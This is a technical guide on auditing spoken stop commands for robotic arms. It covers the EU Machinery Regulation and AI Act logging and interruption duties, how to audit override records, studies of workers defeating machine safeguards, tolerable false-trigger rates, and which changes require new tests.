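| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1, all control systems | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
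| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1, self-evolving systems | Data on safety-related decisions by software | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Matters in AI Act Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others | Not yet settled | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in other products, such as medical devices | Automatic logs and a way to stop the system | At least six months | 2 August 2028 |
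| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its own Annex III | The same | At least six months | 2 December 2027 |

The requirements in the first row justify two fields of the override record, the detector's version and its threshold. A machine must be able to identify its safety software at any time, including the detector's version. It must also collect evidence when somebody changes the software or its configuration. The threshold is part of the configuration, so the machine should record a change from 0.30 to 0.50.

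It is less clear whether the Machinery Regulation requires a record of every spoken stop. The five-year log covers "data generated in relation to an intervention", but the regulation doesn't define "intervention". Elsewhere in the same annex, the word refers to altering hardware or software, so it probably doesn't include shouting "stop". Manufacturers can avoid the question by keeping override records, without audio, for five years after the latest upload. At eight records a week and 3 kilobytes each, that comes to about 6 megabytes.

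The five-year and one-year logs exist only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. An employer could not rely on either provision to track which workers stop a machine most often.

The one-year log of decisions applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". This probably covers a detector that adjusts to its user's voice at home, but probably not one that the manufacturer trained before sale and then left unchanged, although the word "partially" makes the second case arguable. Under the annex, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command, so a machine that waits for the log entry before halting could breach the regulation.

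The AI Act's duties are more general. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. It lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems and lets developers choose the fields for other systems. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or "a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A spoken stop command could count as a similar procedure.

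The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the people or organisations that use the system, to keep its logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19 puts a similar duty on the provider. Because of the exception for data protection law, a care home that keeps its logs for six months can't assume that it may keep the sound clips for as long. It would also have to inform its workers before using the system. A family at home isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

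These four articles don't apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must match Articles 12, 14 and 19 but not 26, so the deployer's six-month log retention requirement may have no counterpart for machines. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

An assistive arm could still come under the AI Act itself. If its maker sells it to compensate for a disability, it may count as a medical device, which would keep it on the list of products to which the Act applies directly. Units of a model already on the market before 2 August 2028 would be exempt unless the design changed significantly.

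### When a fixed keyword rule falls outside

The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A program that compares a typed message with a programmer's list of phrases does not infer, so the program alone falls outside the Act. A trained speech detector does infer, as does a transcription service that supplies the text for such a program to search.

A trained detector is high-risk under the product rules only if it is a safety component and the product requires assessment by an outside body. A stop detector easily meets the first condition, because the 2026 definition covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people. A detector for "Hey Rudi" serves convenience and probably doesn't meet it. The second condition depends on the product. For the Machinery Regulation, EU Monitor's *Annexes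 to COM(2021)202* (2023) lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning among those that need a special assessment procedure. A detector that keeps learning after sale is therefore much more likely to be high-risk than one that stays fixed.

The Machinery Regulation has no exemption for simple software. A plain list of stop phrases in an industrial arm's safety software is subject to the same rules on versions and changes as a trained detector. The regulation's exclusions depend on the type of machine and cover, among other things, motor vehicles, many household appliances, and machines specially built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. A prototype like VoiceGuard would probably qualify for the last exclusion in a European laboratory, but an ordinary commercial arm bought by a laboratory would not.

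OpenClaw has no moving parts, so the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover it, and its abort rule only compares text. Neither law is likely to require a record of the messages the rule fails to match. In Yue's case, the chat preserved them, and her screenshot let others trace the failure to the rule.

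## Auditing the overrides

Each override record describes one stop. An auditor reads all the records from a period to find out how often the direct path fails and whether the people around the machine still leave that path switched on. The audit has six steps, which different people should carry out.

| Step | What to look for | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the records are complete | Missing record numbers, halts without a record, hours without check-ins from the detector | A technician who can't edit the log |
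| 2. Label each trigger | Whether it was real, mistaken, accidental or hostile | Two people working separately, one of whom knows the home or workplace |
| 3. Compute the rates | False triggers per operating hour, with the uncertainty | The auditor |
| 4. Look for missed stops | Requests to stop that appear elsewhere but not in the log | Somebody the users can speak to freely, so not their manager |
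| 5. Test the live path | Whether the machine halts, stays halted and writes a record | The auditor, with the usual operator present |
| 6. Review changes | Updates and new settings since the last full test | An engineer who did not make them |

The first step also determines how many hours to use in calculating the rates. If the detector was off for 100 of 480 operating hours, all its false triggers came from the other 380, and nobody could have stopped the machine by voice while the detector was off.

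The live test should use the machine as its users left it, with the television on if it usually is. The operator says "stop" in the middle of a movement, and the auditor checks that the machine halted, the stop latched and a new record appeared. A few trials will reveal an unplugged microphone, but they can't show that missed commands are rare. The auditor labels these records as tests so that they don't count in the rates.

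The auditor should be someone who would not be embarrassed by the findings. A developer may prefer to believe that the user mumbled, and a caregiver may prefer to forget having raised the threshold. The auditor needs what they know, but should take the log from the copy on another device and report to someone who can take the machine out of service. For a robot arm in a private home, the supplier could send a technician who did not install it.

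### Labelling the triggers

A trigger is *real* if somebody wanted this machine to stop, *mistaken* if the detector took another word or sound for "stop", and *accidental* if a person said the word or a device played it, but it wasn't directed at this machine. It is *hostile* if somebody stopped the machine to cause disruption.

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* uses the definition of an "actionable" alarm from the international standard for medical alarms, which is one where staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to protect the patient. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care qualify. That definition suits a patient monitor, but it would count a stop as false if the user mistakenly thought a cup was about to tip. The detector worked correctly in that case, so reviewers should judge what the speaker wanted rather than whether the danger was real.

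Some triggers will remain unclear, so the auditor can compute the rates twice, counting these triggers first as real and then as false. The auditor needs to count hostile triggers separately, because one person who halts the machine thirty times in an afternoon would distort the rates without showing how well the detector works.

### Stops that left no record

The log's main gap is that it doesn't record stop commands the detector missed. A detector that is losing sensitivity therefore produces fewer false triggers, which makes the log look better. If tape blocked the microphone completely, the log would show no errors at all. The auditor has to look for missed stops in other sources, each of which has its own gaps.

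| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Presses of the emergency stop button, and sudden losses of power | Somebody shouted in vain and then used the button or the plug | Users who can't reach either |
| Near-miss reports | A witness saw the machine ignore a shout | Events that people shrugged off because nobody was hurt |
| Interviews with users and operators | Shouts that had no effect, and stops that people wanted but never asked for | Events that they have forgotten or would rather not mention |
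| Sampled recordings | A "stop" in the sound without a matching record | Everything outside the sample |

Some people want the machine to stop but don't say so. Many workers hesitate to call "stop" when they see a danger, according to SafetyXperts' *Ob Mitarbeitende bei Gefahr „Stopp“ sagen, ist eine Frage der Präventionskultur* (2025), an article in a trade newsletter. These are not strictly missed stops, but the arm still keeps moving. An interviewer will therefore learn more by asking "When did you last want it to stop, and what did you do?" than by asking "Does the voice stop work?"

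Interviews and recordings work best together, because recordings can show what people did and interviews can help explain it. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, combined a questionnaire with video monitoring to study how nurses in a neonatal unit respond to alarms. For a robotic arm at home, the household could agree to a few recorded sessions, which a second, more sensitive detector could search for stop words.

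### A worked audit

All the figures in this example are invented. A robotic arm helps a man at home for 14 hours a week. After 34 weeks it has run for about 480 hours, and the log contains 12 triggers with no gaps in the numbering. The reviewers label three as real and nine as false. Seven of the false triggers were accidental, five from the television and two from telephone calls. The other two were mistaken, because somebody had said "shop" rather than "stop".

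Nine false triggers in 480 hours is one per 53 hours, but a count this small could have been lower or higher by chance. The usual 95% interval for a count of 9 is 4.1 to 17.1, which puts the true rate between one per 117 hours and one per 28. If the designer promised fewer than one per 168 hours, the arm does not meet that limit, because even the lowest rate in the interval is higher.

The other sources reveal two missed stops. One evening, the caregiver pressed the button two seconds after the detector had logged a near match (0.27 against a threshold of 0.30). In the interview, the man recalls saying "stop" on another day while the extractor fan was running. The arm carried on and he waited for it to finish, and the log has no entries from that day.

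The arm missed two of five real requests, or 40%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 85%. This interval is wide, but it is enough for a decision. If the true miss rate were 1%, two or more misses in five requests would happen only about once in 1,000 such audits. The search may also have overlooked some missed stops. The auditor found one through the button log and a different one through the interview, which suggests that others remain undiscovered. If both sources had led to the same event, the auditor could be more confident that the list was complete.

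A random 5% sample of the sound (24 hours) would have had only about a one in ten chance of including at least one of the two missed stops. Recordings are more useful if they cover times when the arm is close to the man or a known source of noise is running.

Changing the threshold can't solve this household's problem, because raising or lowering it makes one of the two errors worse. A microphone on the man's collar should reduce both errors. The room microphone has to stay for visitors, but somebody can move it away from the television. Until the new arrangement has passed its tests, the arm should move slowly, and only while a caregiver is beside the button.

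Five real stop requests in 34 weeks are too few to show whether the repair worked, so the auditor has to stage about 300 stops, as is done before a release. Counting false triggers takes three weeks of continuous listening, which the detector can do while the arm is switched off.

### What people do about needless stops

People often disable safety devices that annoy them. The best evidence about machines comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study done for Germany's statutory accident insurers. It covers *defeating*, which means bypassing or removing protective devices. The researchers collected 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists, and analysed 202 defeated devices in metalworking companies.

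The respondents estimated that people had defeated almost 37% of protective devices. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an account of the same study, divides this into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are opinions, not counts, and the companies' safety specialists gave a lower estimate of nearly a third.

The 202 cases are firmer evidence of how people defeat safety devices. Defeating a device took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases needed no special tool or key. When somebody had defeated a device for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, it stayed defeated during automatic operation in 69% of cases. Most of the machines were less than ten years old. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.23 on average, and operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld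 and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since somebody who has often worked without the guard and come to no harm concludes that doing so isn't dangerous.

The operators often had good reasons to defeat the devices, which hid the work from view or slowed it down. For 30 to 40% of the machines whose devices were defeated for automatic operation or set-up, there was no safe way to do the job with the device in place. According to *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a British study of computer-controlled machine tools similarly identified poor machine design as a major factor.

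A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, questioned 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37% because it covers machines in all sectors rather than devices in metalworking. The newer estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6%, so it is hard to say whether anything has improved there.

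The DGUV survey also gives a strong reason not to have line managers do the audit. About half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. Where superiors tolerated this, the estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards was 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was 36.8%, compared with 17.9%. The accident rate seems to be the share of respondents who knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. Respondents who know that superiors tolerate defeated safeguards may also be more likely to hear about accidents, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

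None of these safeguards responded to a spoken word, and many of them hindered work all day. A spoken stop hinders work only when it goes off by mistake, and smoke alarms are more like it in that respect. For *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, Mueller, Alter and colleagues (2008) installed one of two types of alarm in each of 761 households in Washington State. After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason was a disconnected or missing battery.

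Ionisation smoke alarms react more readily to cooking. In a trial in 628 rural Iowa homes, Yang, Jones and colleagues studied the smoke alarm nearest the kitchen (*Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*). Households with an ionisation alarm reported nuisance alarms about twice as often as the others (25.6% against 13.3%). After 42 months, 80.0% of the ionisation alarms still worked, compared with 86.4% of the others. Devices with reported nuisance alarms had about half the odds of still working as those without.

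The Iowa trial also shows that an early audit can be too reassuring. After 12 months, 93.5% of the ionisation alarms and 94.6% of the photoelectric ones worked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People may respond less to a device even if they leave it on. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms they expected.

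A spoken stop halts the arm whether or not anyone believes the alarm, but the person who resets the arm can still skip the inspection.

### How many false triggers are tolerable

A needless halt does the most harm if it leads someone to disable the spoken stop command. That risk determines how many false triggers are acceptable.

Suppose there are *r* false triggers per hour, each leads somebody to switch the detector off with probability *q*, and it stays off for an average of *T* operating hours before anyone notices. As long as the result is small, the detector is then off for a fraction *rqT* of the time. If the designer accepts a fraction *b*, the limit is

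*r* ≤ *b* / (*qT*).

If an audit every 480 hours is the only check, a detector that somebody switches off stays off for an average of 240 hours. Let *b* be 1%.

| Chance that a false trigger leads to switching off (*q*) | Noticed after 240 hours | Noticed after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | One per 48 hours | One per 1.6 hours |
| 1 in 50 | One per 480 hours | One per 16 hours |

The arm in the worked audit, at one per 53 hours, is just within the limit in the top left cell and far outside the one below it. Nobody knows which limit applies. Even if the household has left the detector on after each of nine false triggers, *q* could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Shortening *T* is much easier. A warning light for when the detector is off, and a rule that somebody deals with it the same day, relax the limit thirtyfold.

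Bliss and colleagues' result suggests a second limit. Three of the 12 triggers were real, so a caregiver who behaved like the students would inspect the arm properly after only one halt in four. For the caregiver to inspect it after at least half of the halts, false triggers must not outnumber real ones. At three real triggers in 480 hours, that allows at most one false trigger per 160 hours, and the whole interval of 28 to 117 hours per false trigger falls short of this. Extrapolating from students and cockpit alarms to a caregiver with a robot arm is a big step, so 160 hours is a target rather than a proven limit.

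No detector will meet this second limit on a machine that needs a real stop only once a year. The reset then has to enforce the inspection, for example with a button that somebody can reach only by walking round the arm.

### Signs that people are muting the stop

Nurses who have had enough of alarms silence them, respond late, ignore them, or deactivate them without looking for the cause. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counts all of these as ineffective responses. They made up 61.1% of responses before the nurses received a manual on managing alarms and 53.06% afterwards. A caregiver who has had enough of needless stops may leave similar traces in the log:

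- The time between halt and reset shrinks from a couple of minutes to a few seconds, or the reason given is always "false alarm".
- Somebody raises the threshold or turns down the microphone soon after a run of false triggers.
- The background noise at the microphone drops and stays low, as it would under tape or a cushion.
- Button presses and unplugged power supplies become more common while spoken stops become rarer.
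- The triggers cease altogether.

The last sign, an absence of false triggers, is easy to mistake for success. At the rate in the worked audit, 240 operating hours should produce four or five false triggers, and the chance of none is about 1%. If nobody has changed the equipment, the auditor should examine the microphone before concluding that the system has improved.

Auditors can't rely on the current settings alone, because people can restore them before a visit. In the German study, people could have quickly undone about 90% of the defeats. The history of the settings is harder to alter if the log is append-only.

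An auditor who finds a muted detector should first treat it as a fault in the machine. If the arm freezes whenever the household watches television, a caregiver who is warned not to mute the detector will mute it again during the next film. DGUV similarly attributes much of the bypassing of safeguards to machines that lack a suitable operating mode for a necessary task, and warns that a bypass made for a rare task can become permanent. The man might, for instance, need a way to park the arm safely during a film, so that it doesn't need to listen while parked.

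### Which changes require new tests

Test results apply only to the machine as tested. New tests are needed after any change that could alter how the safety keyword sounds at the detector, how the message reaches the controller or how the controller responds to it.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Detector version or threshold | Missed stops, false triggers and delay |
| Microphone, its position or its driver | Missed stops, false triggers and delay |
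| New stop phrase or language | Missed stops for the new phrase, false triggers for the whole list |
| Controller software | Delay, the response in every state, motion after the stop, the latch and the reset |
| Arm speed, gripper or maximum load | Stopping distance and the responses that involve a load |
| Language model on a separate computer | A few live stops, and any stop function the model can call |
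| Language model moved to the detector's computer | Missed stops and delay, with the computer fully loaded |
| New user, new room or new television | Live stops by the user, and a count of false triggers over the next weeks |

A keyword list that covers more languages needs closer checking than it usually gets. Adding "halt" for a German household could cause false stops, because Germans also use it as a filler word, roughly like "just" or "simply", and some speakers say it very often. An English-speaking developer might not discover this until users complained, though a native speaker would notice it quickly.

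VoiceGuard shows how a change to the model path can affect the direct path. Xiao and Cossovich note that another audio model with function calling could replace Gemini. Since "stop" never passes through that model, the stop tests should remain valid after the swap. They also plan to route requests on the device, so that the arm no longer needs a network. If that device is the laptop that runs the stop detector, the two programs will compete for the processor, and the detector might take longer to report a match when the model is busy, even though its code is unchanged.

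Some changes happen without the owner's knowledge. For example, Sangchai and colleagues' robot arm in Bangkok depends on a commercial transcription service, whose operator could replace the recogniser at any time. The owner can detect this by playing the same recordings of "stop" to the arm every week. If it recognised all 300 last week and only 288 this week, something has changed, even if the arm's own software is the same.

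An urgent security update can't wait for three weeks of listening for false triggers. The engineer can test for missed stops and delay on the same day, using recordings and a few live stops, then count false triggers once the arm is back in use. This may cause some needless halts, but it avoids running the arm before the risk of missed stops has been tested. If the arm fails the same-day tests, the engineer restores the old version, or keeps the arm off if the old version is no longer safe to run.

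Whoever makes a change should enter it in a list before installing it, and somebody else should approve it once the tests are complete. The override records can be checked against that list, because each one contains the detector's version and threshold. If record 209 shows version 2.4 and the list ends at 2.3, somebody has updated the detector without listing the change, and every stop since then has relied on untested software.
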